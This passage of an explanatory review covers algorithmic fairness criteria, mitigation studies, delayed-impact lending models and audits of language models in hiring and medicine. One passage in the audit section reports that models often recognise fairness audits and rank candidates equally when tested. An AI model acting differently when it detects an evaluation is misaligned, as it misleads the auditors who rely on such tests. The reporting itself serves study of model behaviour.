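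Rodolfa and colleagues wanted each program to reach the same share of people in need in every group, which means equal false negative rates. At first the shares were far apart, and in Kansas the share was at least 40% higher for white people than for Black people. They then gave each group its own cut-off, chosen to equalise the shares on past data while keeping the number of places fixed, and tested the cut-offs on later data. The gaps mostly closed, and the share of places that went to people in need changed by less than one percentage point in all four programs.

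One possible reason is that people just below a high cut-off are nearly as likely to be in need as people just above it. Suppose a program with 500 places replaces 50 people who each have a 50% chance of being in need with 50 who each have a 45% chance. On average, it reaches 2.5 fewer people in need, equal to 0.5% of its places. Rodolfa and colleagues expect the loss to be larger when there are more places or when a model predicts much less well for one group.

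This is good evidence that a model can meet one well-chosen criterion with little loss of accuracy. It does not bear directly on the impossibility theorems, because Rodolfa and colleagues did not also try to equalise false positive rates or predictive values.

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, did try to satisfy independence, separation and sufficiency together. Their optimiser sorts people into bands by score, then moves some people to other bands, with different probabilities for each group. It looks for the smallest movement that keeps all three gaps within set limits. In two comparisons with earlier methods, they set the limits at no more than half of the original gaps. These are the results on new data, where each gap is the largest in any band, in percentage points:

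| | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Independence gap | 1.2 → 0.9 | 2.1 → 1.1 |
| Separation gap | 2.7 → 1.7 | 3.3 → 1.4 |
| Sufficiency gap | 10.9 → 9.9 | 14.7 → 15.5 |

The optimiser barely changed accuracy, measured by how often the model scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. Hsu and colleagues conclude that trade-offs between fairness definitions can also be negligible. Their results only partly support this, because the largest of the three gaps hardly changed.

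### Where adjusting cut-offs helped and harmed

Methods like these need to work on many kinds of data to be useful. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested one widely available tool, ThresholdOptimizer, which sets separate cut-offs for each group after a model has been trained. The trial had eight parts, two of which used the same law school data. In one set of runs, the tool tried to equalise the share of people flagged in each group. These are the gaps between the most-flagged and least-flagged groups for one type of model, gradient boosting:

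| Data and groups | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| Law school, by race | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| US income, by race | 30.2 | 37.3 |
| Student maths results, by sex | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Health survey, by race | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Consumer loans, by income | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Farm business loans, by type of business | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Across all the models, the tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap started above 20 points, and increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap started below 5 points. Narla therefore recommends measuring the gap before trying to correct it.

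Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a prediction about a single person could decide the size of the gap. When Narla counted only groups of at least 30 people, the tool reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. For gradient boosting, the gap fell from 36 to 20 points on COMPAS and from 30 to 8 points on US income. The remaining failure involved a model that had almost memorised its training data, so the cut-offs chosen on that data did not suit new people. Choosing the cut-offs on separate data fixed the problem.

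The small gaps that grew did so only slightly. The largest increase, from 0.9 to 3.1 points for farm business loans, left the gap well below the 10 points that Narla treats as broadly acceptable. How the tool reached near-equality is more worrying. Before the correction, the gradient boosting model predicted default for under 4% of consumer borrowers, and it flagged the poorest quarter 2.8 times as often as the richest. Afterwards, it flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, twice the actual rate of default. A lender that refused everyone the model flagged would turn away far more poor borrowers than before.

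The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, three models closed nearly all of the gap, but two of them lost about 15 points of accuracy and the third lost only 1. On the health survey, the loss was between 7 and 13 points. These figures probably overstate the accuracy lost to fairness, because the tool also changed the models' objective to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy among people with the outcome and the accuracy among people without it. If 90% of students pass an exam, predicting that everyone passes gives an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of fairness.

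### Removing information about groups

Another approach is to hide people's groups from the model, as in the fair-feature methods that Smola and Smola tested. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that this can create new bias when base rates differ. A model with no information about group membership has to flag the same share of each group, so its error rates in two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 25% and the model flags half of each group. Even if it finds everyone with the outcome, it wrongly flags a quarter of the second group.

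Parikh and colleagues tested this on five data sets of personal records and two chest X-ray tasks. They made the base rates differ more by removing half of the people with the outcome from one group. One version of the method removed information about groups altogether. The other removed it only among people with the same outcome, which should lead to separation. The table gives the gap in error rates between groups, in percentage points:

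| Task | Ordinary model | Group information removed | Removed among people with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult data set) | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch data set | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Crime in US communities | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| COMPAS | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-ray, fluid in the lungs | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Trying to remove all the group information nearly equalised the share of people flagged across groups in every task, but it widened the gap in error rates in four of the seven. On the Dutch data, the model also became much less accurate. The gap in error rates did shrink on COMPAS and the X-rays. Parikh and colleagues suggest that ordinary models store more group information than they need and that removing the excess can help, though none of the methods they tried removed all of it.

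The second version did better, reducing the gap in error rates in six of the seven tasks with little loss of accuracy. The seventh task had very little data for one group. However, the gap in positive predictive values grew in six tasks, including the income data, where it rose from 18 points to 40. This fits Elzayn and Goldin's finding that mitigation mostly replaces one fairness violation with another.

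### Who sets the tolerance

Whether a tool counts as nearly fair depends on the tolerance and on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. The false positive rates of 10.7% and 8.3% in the first example differ by only 2.4 points, well within a 5-point tolerance. But the first is 1.29 times the second, so the rates fail the ratio test that Bell and colleagues used on real data. They chose ratios because a 5-point tolerance would accept rates of 0.2% and 4%, even though one is twenty times the other.

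A developer can sometimes pass the stricter test by spreading the difference across several rates. If the first group's PPV rises to 77% and its FNR to 27%, its FPR falls to 9.3%, and all three rates are within 20% of the second group's.

Common tolerances are mostly conventions. Narla describes the 10-point limit as a research convention. The four-fifths rule comes from US employment guidelines, which treat a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. Neither limit accounts for how much harm a mistake does. A 5-point gap in false positive rates means 500 extra mistakes for every 10,000 people without the outcome. That might be tolerable if each mistake is an unnecessary offer of tutoring, but much less so if it is a night in jail.

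Bell and colleagues say that developers should set the tolerance in advance and consult experts in the field and the people affected. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, also want explicit tolerances that depend on the context. They argue that developers should keep conflicting criteria because each expresses a moral view that some people hold, and dropping one leaves those people unrepresented. They also think that a model trained to meet several criteria is less likely to exploit the flaws of any one of them.

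Using several criteria makes it harder to hide a disparity. But Hedden's coin example gives us reason to doubt that fairness requires meeting every criterion, and setting tolerances still involves choosing between criteria. In the COMPAS dispute, a tight limit on differences in predictive value and a loose one on differences in error rates would have favoured Northpointe, and the reverse would have favoured ProPublica. The two sides would probably have disagreed about the limits instead of the criteria.

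### When base rates differ widely

Near-equality becomes much harder to reach as base rates move apart. In the example with base rates of 50% and 25%, the false positive rates were 25% and 8.3%. Suppose a developer uses all of a 5-point tolerance on PPV and FNR, giving the first group a PPV of 77.5% and an FNR of 27.5%, and the second group 72.5% and 22.5%. The false positive rates are then 21% and 9.8%, still 11 points apart.

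A more accurate tool would narrow the gap. With a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 25% in both groups, the false positive rate would be 8.3% in the first group and 2.8% in the second. But people without the outcome would still be three times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group. When PPVs and FNRs are equal, that ratio depends only on the base rates, so greater accuracy reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't change the ratio.

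Base rates can also change after a tool has passed its tests. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates, then tested them on data where the rates differed. For models with group information removed, the gap between groups in the share of people flagged grew from 2 percentage points to 19. When the researchers instead removed that information only among people with the same outcome, the gap in error rates stayed small.

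### Whether parity survives better measurement

A tool can also appear fair because the records used to test it are biased. Suppose 50 younger and 50 older applicants are qualified for a job, but employers invite 40 of the younger ones and 30 of the older ones to interview. A program that predicts these invitations perfectly makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies separation and sufficiency exactly. It still rejects 20 qualified older applicants and 10 qualified younger ones.

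Sariola, Button and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, looked for this problem in hiring, using data from an audit study of age discrimination. In an audit study, researchers send employers made-up applications that differ in only one trait, so they know which applicants are equally qualified. Sariola and colleagues tested a common remedy, resampling the training data until every group has the same success rate. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that the resulting programs looked unbiased on the usual measures but had a 10-percentage-point disparity once the researchers corrected the test data for bias. In some cases, the correction reversed the direction of the measured discrimination.

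A gap of that size is larger than many of the tolerances discussed above. The problem is most serious where the recorded outcome is itself a decision that may be prejudiced, such as an invitation to interview or an arrest. It is less serious for outcomes such as marks in anonymously graded exams, where the grader does not know the candidate's group.

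## The view that the injustice lies outside the model

Correcting biased records, as Sariola and colleagues did, helps when the records misstate what happened, but accurate records can also describe an unjust situation. Hedden allows for this when he says unfairness may lie in background conditions instead of the predictor. Green (2022) bases his approach on this idea in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. He thinks the impossibility theorems seem to leave no way forward only because researchers study one decision and take everything around it as given.

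### Formal and substantive fairness

Formal fairness requires a decision-maker to apply the same standard to everyone at a single decision point, based on their characteristics at that moment. A college meets this requirement by treating applicants with similar grades alike, even if the Black applicants went to much worse schools. Green classifies both separation and sufficiency as formal. Substantive fairness also concerns why the groups have different grades and what happens to the people the college rejects.

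Green draws two kinds of reform from the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin. His "relational response" reduces differences between groups before the decision, for instance by funding schools more equally. His "structural response" reduces how much depends on the decision, for instance by creating more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

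Green's main argument against purely formal fairness is that even a perfect predictor could perpetuate injustice. By ProPublica's counts, a tool that made no mistakes would flag 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants, and it would satisfy both separation and sufficiency. If judges jailed everyone it flagged, they would jail Black defendants about 30% more often than white defendants. Green argues that the difference in reoffending is real, that past and present discrimination caused much of it, and that jailing people on this basis punishes Black communities for conditions imposed on them.

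Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, points to harms that no comparison between groups would reveal. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they might commit, and people have long debated whether a state may do that to anyone.

### Green's three steps for pretrial release

Green proposes that reformers work through three steps before deciding whether to use an algorithm.

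1. **Diagnose the inequality.** Reformers ask whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy, in which dominant groups treat others as inferior, and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, the usual fairness criteria are appropriate. For pretrial release, Green answers yes to both. Discrimination has contributed to the difference in reoffending, and detention costs defendants their freedom, makes conviction more likely and reduces their later employment.
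2. **Identify reforms.** The relational response is to reduce the difference in risk, through better access to education, welfare and housing, and to decriminalise behaviour that governments criminalised in order to subjugate minorities. The structural response is to detain fewer people, offer support to those at high risk, and limit the damage that detention does to their cases and careers.
3. **Consider what algorithms could contribute.** They could help people get welfare or housing, speed up the clearing of criminal records, or direct support to high-risk defendants. Green expects that for many reforms an algorithm will be unnecessary or even harmful.

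The evidence for the structural reforms is encouraging but limited. Green cites several places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. We can learn little from this about people accused of violent crimes, for whom the decision is hardest. He also cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who used the random assignment of judges to estimate the effects of detention. Detention prevented some crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on future crime.

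Only the relational response reduces the conflict between criteria, because it brings base rates closer together. The structural response leaves the conflict in place but makes it matter less, because it makes mistakes less harmful.

Green acknowledges that his two diagnostic questions have no neutral answers. Supporters of formal fairness tend to answer no to both, even about pretrial detention. Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in the answers, because he thinks they are generally better at recognising hierarchies. That may be true, but giving them a say will not resolve disagreements about which inequalities are unjust.

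### Whether base rates can change

In *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024), the philosopher Otto Sahlgren explains more precisely what "impossible" means here, using ideas from political philosophy about feasibility, or what people can realistically bring about. He distinguishes hard constraints, such as the laws of logic, which cannot be lifted, from soft constraints, such as a shortage of money or political will, which make something less likely but can change.

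The theorems are hard constraints, but they apply only when base rates differ, and no law of logic or nature requires base rates to differ. Unequal base rates are therefore a soft constraint. Sahlgren calls his conclusion "cautiously optimistic". Separation and sufficiency may be jointly infeasible now but become feasible later, if people act together to remove the inequalities that feed into a decision. They may be feasible sooner in a restricted setting, such as one town or school, where base rates may be closer than in a whole country.

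Even with equal base rates, a tool could violate the criteria, as Hedden's coin predictor does. Narrowing the setting to a single town also gives the model fewer examples to learn from.

Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, agree that feasibility matters but argue that it does not settle the main moral questions. It does not determine which inequalities matter. A difference in base rates between men and women seems important, while one between people with large and small feet probably is not. It also does not determine what we should do while base rates remain unequal. We might stop using predictive models, or conclude that an imperfect model is still the most just option available.

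Erman and colleagues also doubt that a more local tool is always better. Almost any ideal is achievable if the setting is small enough, and a society might be fairer overall with a tool that covers more people, even if it violates one of the criteria. They warn against giving too much weight to what seems feasible today, since people once thought it infeasible to abolish slavery or give women the vote. Something that becomes feasible "later" could do so next year or in the distant future, and these call for different decisions now.

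This shows that Sahlgren's optimism offers little guidance to a court that has to decide about a defendant this week. It doesn't refute his argument, which is about what is attainable.

### How a fair rule can leave a group worse off

Decisions made with the tool can change the base rates, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. They affect the people they are about, and so change the data for later decisions. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that a bank's lending rule can satisfy a fairness criterion when it is applied and still later harm the group the criterion was meant to help.

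In their model, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after defaulting. Being refused a loan has no effect. If a borrower's chance of repaying is r, the expected change from a loan is

75r − 150(1 − r),

which is positive only if r is above two-thirds. A loan to anyone less likely to repay will, on average, lower their score.

Suppose a bank makes $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, so it breaks even when r is 80%. It serves a smaller group of 100 people and a larger group of 400:

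| Chance of repaying | Smaller group | Larger group | Expected change in score | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 20 | 320 | +57 | $60 |
| 72% | 20 | 0 | +12 | −$40 |
| 40% | 60 | 80 | −60 | −$200 |

If the bank cares only about profit, it lends to everyone in the top row, which is 20% of the smaller group and 80% of the larger one. The most profitable way to achieve demographic parity is to lend to 80% of both groups, because cutting loans to the larger group would cost the bank more than bad loans to the smaller one. The table compares these two rules with one that does the most for the smaller group's average score:

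| Rule | Loans to smaller group | Bank's profit | Change in smaller group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20 | $20,400 | +11.4 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | $11,600 | −10.2 |
| Best average score for smaller group | 40 | $19,600 | +13.8 |

Under demographic parity, 40 people get loans they will probably not repay. The bank loses money and the group's average score falls. In this model, people with lower scores are less likely to repay, so the group will look riskier in the next set of records. The larger group gains 45.6 points under all three rules, so the gap between the groups widens under each rule, but most under demographic parity.

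The result depends on the bank's incentives. If a default cost the bank $1,000, it would achieve parity by cutting the larger group's loans from 320 to 80. The smaller group would get the same 20 loans as before, and its average score would still rise by 11.4.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran their model on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. When the lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When the lender lost ten times as much, demographic parity did not lower it. A rule that equalised lending rates only among people who would repay caused no decline in either case, though they prove that it can in others. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers assumed that a score rises 75 points after repayment and falls 150 after default, so the result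 is evidence that the harm is possible, but not that any bank has caused it.

Mistakes in the data can reverse the conclusion. If the bank underestimates how likely the smaller group is to repay, it will lend that group too little, and a rule that requires more loans is more likely to help.

### How decisions can narrow the gap

More recently, researchers have looked for rules that improve a group's position over time. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapt Liu and colleagues' model to ask when a fairer rule would also be better for the lender, once each rule has affected borrowers.

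A loan to an applicant whose chance of repaying is exactly at the lender's break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. An applicant who repays comes back as a better customer, and the lender can refuse one who defaults the next time they apply. Lending slightly below the break-even point therefore costs little at first and can pay off later. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, giving fairness little or no weight is worse for both the lender and the worst-off group than giving it more. The proof covers rules that reduce the burden on the worst-off group. A rule that only reduces the gap between groups may also turn away good applicants from the better-off group, and the lender's gains then have to outweigh that loss.

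This is compatible with the harm in the lending example. The bank breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, and borrowers' scores rise on average as long as the chance is above 67%. Loans to people with a chance between 67% and 80% therefore help them on average, while loans to people far below 67% harm them.

However, a lender can gain later from outcomes that hurt borrowers. A lender that aims to predict accurately can benefit when people default, because their lower scores make them easier to classify.

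Decisions could even equalise base rates. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, model an employer whose hiring policy affects whether workers train. Workers weigh the cost of training, which may be higher for one group, against the better chance of earning a wage. An employer with enough flexibility in its policy can make both groups equally productive in the long run. Independence, separation and sufficiency can then all hold, even though the employer's predictions are imperfect.

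This gives Sahlgren's argument a mechanism, but the mechanism requires an employer that is influential enough to change how a whole workforce trains and that knows how workers will respond. Somerstep and colleagues also consider only where the process ends up, so they do not address what the employer owes people who apply in the meantime.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) reaches a similarly hopeful result in another simplified model. Requiring fairness immediately can be expensive even when the groups are nearly identical, but simple policies of investing in people can eliminate disparities over time at low cost.

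In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a gap is closing. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that measuring a disparity only among people with known outcomes guarantees nothing about the disparity in the whole population. The paper proposes a method that predicts the missing outcomes. Its results came close to those of a program given the true disparity, though only in partly simulated tests.

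### What a developer can still choose

The main objection to looking outside the model is that developers usually cannot change what they find there, because schools, housing and criminal law are matters for governments. When a court asks a developer for a risk tool, the developer still has to choose a model or decline to build one. If the court will jail people based on scores whatever the developer says, Green's steps do not determine whether to equalise error rates or predictive values.

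Declining to use a risk tool also has consequences, because judges will go on deciding without it. Narayanan cites a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which algorithmic predictions could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. But Green reports that in practice, risk tools have not produced the expected increase in releases, largely because judges respond to them in punitive and racially biased ways. Testing the model alone would not have revealed that a tool in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black defendants, because the disparity arose when judges in mostly white rural counties responded to the tool differently from judges elsewhere.

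Developers and their clients control more than the choice of criterion, which weakens the objection. For example, they can question the risk cut-off for detention. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various periods in jail. Respondents thought jail was so bad that, they concluded, no existing tool could identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. Other methods might give a different answer, but a developer could reasonably ask a court what level of risk justifies detention before building anything.

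A social service could spend less on prediction and more on places in its program, which can do more good overall even if the model becomes slightly worse at finding the neediest people. A college could predict which students would benefit from tutoring instead of which will drop out, since a student who plans to leave to found a company has little use for tutoring. An agency that accuses people of welfare fraud could pay for staff to hear appeals, though Narayanan notes that agencies tend to resist this because it reduces the savings from automation.

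Developers can also account for delayed effects during training. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method that looks for the most accurate model whose later effects on people stay within set limits. This requires data on those effects, and the right choice can depend on them. In the lending example, demographic parity harmed the smaller group because a default lowered a borrower's credit score by 150 points. If a default lowered it by less than 50 points, even the loans to people with a 40% chance of repaying would raise scores on average, and parity would be the best of the three rules for the group.

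## Whether the arguments apply to general-purpose language models

A developer can ask a court what level of risk justifies detention only if they know that the system is for courts. Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from vast amounts of text how to respond to almost any request, so the companies behind them usually do not know what they will be used for. The same model may rank job applicants for one customer and write a wedding speech for another. The arguments about fairness criteria apply fully to the ranking, but it is unclear what they would mean for the speech.

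### Scoring and sorting people

A court could give a language model a defendant's answers to the COMPAS questionnaire and ask whether police will arrest that person again. Each defendant would then fall into one of the four categories that ProPublica counted, and Chouldechova's equation follows from those counts alone. The conflict between separation and sufficiency is therefore the same whether a prediction comes from a formula, a judge or a language model.

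Measuring how far a language model misses each criterion may be harder than it is for an ordinary risk tool. Developers of a risk tool need past cases to train it, and they can set some aside to measure its errors. An employer can turn a language model into a résumé screener by typing one sentence, without collecting any past cases to test it on. The model's training data are little help because a body of text is not a database of people and has no identifiable target population, as Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*.

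### Open requests

Most requests to general-purpose language models are not for predictions about people. Suppose people ask a model to write reference letters, and an auditor wants to apply the three criteria to the letters.

Independence requires outputs to have the same distribution in every group, so the auditor must choose something to measure, such as a letter's length or how often it contains the word "brilliant". Letters that match on one measure can differ on many others. The auditor must also decide whether the groups are the people who request letters or the people the letters describe, and what the right distribution is. Anthis and colleagues give the example of searching for pictures of a CEO. Half of the pictures could show women, or the share of women could match their share of CEOs where the user lives.

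Separation compares people with the same actual outcome, so it can't be applied to a letter, which has no outcome to compare it with. Some open requests do have right answers, though. For factual questions, an auditor can compare error rates between speakers of different languages.

The auditor could test sufficiency by tracking the people described as "outstanding" in their letters and checking whether they did equally well across groups. But someone would first have to decide which jobs to consider and what counts as doing well in them.

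Each of these tests turns the open request into a specific use, with its own outcome, population or list of groups. The impossibility theorems do not apply without an outcome, because there are no base rates or error rates. The letters could still be unfair to people, for instance by praising women for kindness and equally able men for talent.

### The argument that a fair language model is impossible

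Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model cannot meet even one demanding criterion of fairness. One reason concerns unawareness, the requirement that a system not use sensitive facts such as gender. A bank can delete the gender column from its records, but ordinary text has no such column. Deleting "in Portugal" from a story about a woman who grew up there would remove the reason she found it easy to travel in South America. Models can also infer an author's age, location and gender from online posts. Failing to achieve unawareness is a weak reason to call a model unfair, though, since Hedden's coin example showed that a fair predictor may need information about people's groups.

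A stronger reason is that one model serves many populations. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no useful model can be fair on every possible population. For example, a useful hiring rule treats some applicants differently from others, such as those with and without a degree. If degrees are equally common among men and women in one town but not in the next, the rule will satisfy independence only in the first.

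The same is true of any fixed rule, including an ordinary classifier. A language model has users everywhere, but a company that builds a résumé screener from one can test it on its own applicants and adjust the cut-offs, just as a county can test a risk tool on its own residents. The proof rules out a model that is fair everywhere without adjustment, but a model may still be fair in particular uses.

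Different tasks also need different information. Gender should usually play no part in a lending decision, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient could be pregnant. Removing gender from a model used for both would make lending fairer but would also make the model less useful to the doctor. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give the example of old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying a house. If developers altered a model to avoid racist language, it might no longer be able to find these clauses.

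Anthis and colleagues conclude that developers would have to change a model with "surgical precision" for each task, which they call infeasible with current methods. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for hiring. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a way to find and cancel out the patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to race and gender. This cut differences in interview rates from as much as 12% to below 2.5% in every test, and largely preserved the model's performance. A company could apply the edit only when the model screens résumés. However, Parikh and colleagues found that removing information about groups can make error rates less equal.

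Anthis and colleagues also point out that combining fair components does not guarantee a fair system. Suppose applicants must pass two programs, each of which passes half of the men and half of the women. If the programs pass the same men but different women, half of the men get through and none of the women do. Many products combine several models, such as one that interprets a request and another that draws a picture.

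Their last difficulty concerns the people who produce information. A search engine can share visitors fairly among websites about coffee, but if a language model answers the user's question directly, those websites may get no visitors.

None of this has been proved for language models. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the difficulties. In Sahlgren's terms, several obstacles are soft constraints. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that one model could check another's responses for fairness in context, but warn that the checker might reinforce its own blind spots. Parziale and Palomba (2026), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, built an early system of this kind, which revises responses before the user sees them. It produced responses that complied with its fairness requirements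 in all eight configurations they tried, though whether such responses are fair depends on whether the requirements are right.

### Difference awareness

If the right treatment depends on the task, a model needs to tell when it should treat groups alike and when it should not. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating groups alike, without checking whether a model could make this distinction.

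They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Four sets are about facts, including US law. One question describes a shop that bans headwear and asks which item it could refuse to let a job candidate wear: a baseball cap, a hijab or neither. The answer is the baseball cap, because employers must make reasonable allowances for religious practice. The other four are about values. For example, one asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither into a particular occupation.

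Wang and colleagues score the answers in two ways:

- Difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction.
- Contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike).

A model that always treated groups alike would score 0 on difference awareness. A model that answered every first-half question correctly but also singled out a group in every second-half question would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness. Random guessing would score about one-third on both.

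Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored highest on existing fairness tests, with at least 0.95 out of 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues think difference awareness depends more on how developers train models to behave.

They also tried four prompts that other researchers had proposed for reducing bias, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would switch to saying that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions led models to make more of them where they should not have.

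The factual questions are the strongest evidence of a problem. On the questions about values, a low score may only mean that the model's answers reflect values different from those built into the test. Someone who opposes affirmative action would be marked wrong on many of the recruitment questions. Wang and colleagues accept that people can dispute these values and advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose.

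Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether a question called for a distinction before answering it. On the four question sets about values, this method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

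Better judgement may explain little of the improvement. Half of the questions in each set call for a distinction, but GPT-5.6 Luna classified 97% of the recruitment questions and only 11% of the cultural appropriation questions as calling for one. A model that nearly always makes a distinction will score well on difference awareness whether or not it can tell which questions call for one. On two of the four sets, giving models the correct first decision barely changed their final answers.

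### Audits in hiring and medicine

Most audits of language models test something simpler, which is whether a person's identity changes the response when everything else stays the same. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models real job postings and pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. For each candidate, the model answered yes or no to a phone interview. There were 24,024 pairs for race and twice as many for gender. These are the gaps for five of the models, in percentage points:

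| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates by slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found among large US employers in a similar field experiment. Every newer model either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, or had no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations and suggest that changes in training caused it. The evidence that older models favoured white candidates comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model in the study from 2023.

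*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. It used 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of its 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any demographic difference. Being listed first raised a candidate by about a tenth of a place in the rankings.

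They also found that models can often recognise an audit. When the candidates in a ranking differed only in name, the models ranked them all equally. Asked afterwards what the request was for, models described it as a fairness test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates also differed in quality. There was no clear racial gap even when quality differed, although the lending and triage tests could have missed a small one.

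A method that reduces bias in one setting may not work in another. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness* found the 12% differences in interview rates only after adding realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Simple prompts against bias had seemed to work, but they failed once these details were included.

In medicine, the results depend on which groups and decisions researchers examine. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients, and that clinical guidelines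 did not support these differences.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, found much less bias. They tested 17 models on 56 cases, varying the patient's race and sex, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the study. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less certain. For some models, Young and Matthews could not rule out a gap of 10 percentage points in how often the model offered patients an opioid.

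The two medical studies do not contradict each other, because Young and Matthews looked only at pain and did not vary income or sexual orientation. In their study, the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male patients got the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

Audits that change only a person's identity cannot show whether a model satisfies separation or sufficiency, because they do not compare its answers with actual outcomes. A screener could ignore names and still reject qualified women more often than qualified men, for example by marking down career breaks. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) comes closer to measuring errors by using pairs of résumés in which one candidate is clearly better qualified. Most models chose that candidate more than 95% of the time when the gap in qualifications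 was large, but many did so less than 90% of the time when it was small.

### Whether a model can be fair

Independence, separation and sufficiency can only be properties of a particular use of a language model, because each concerns a specific set of people and outputs, and separation and sufficiency also require an outcome. Raman and colleagues think the same is true of fairness in general. They propose that companies that supply models study how design choices affect later uses, and that companies that build products from those models test the products in context.

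The model itself still matters, because it can have tendencies that make unfair results more likely in many uses. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, favored white names on average across about 6,000 job postings, so an employer had reason to expect this bias before running its own tests. A model's developer is often best placed to correct such tendencies.

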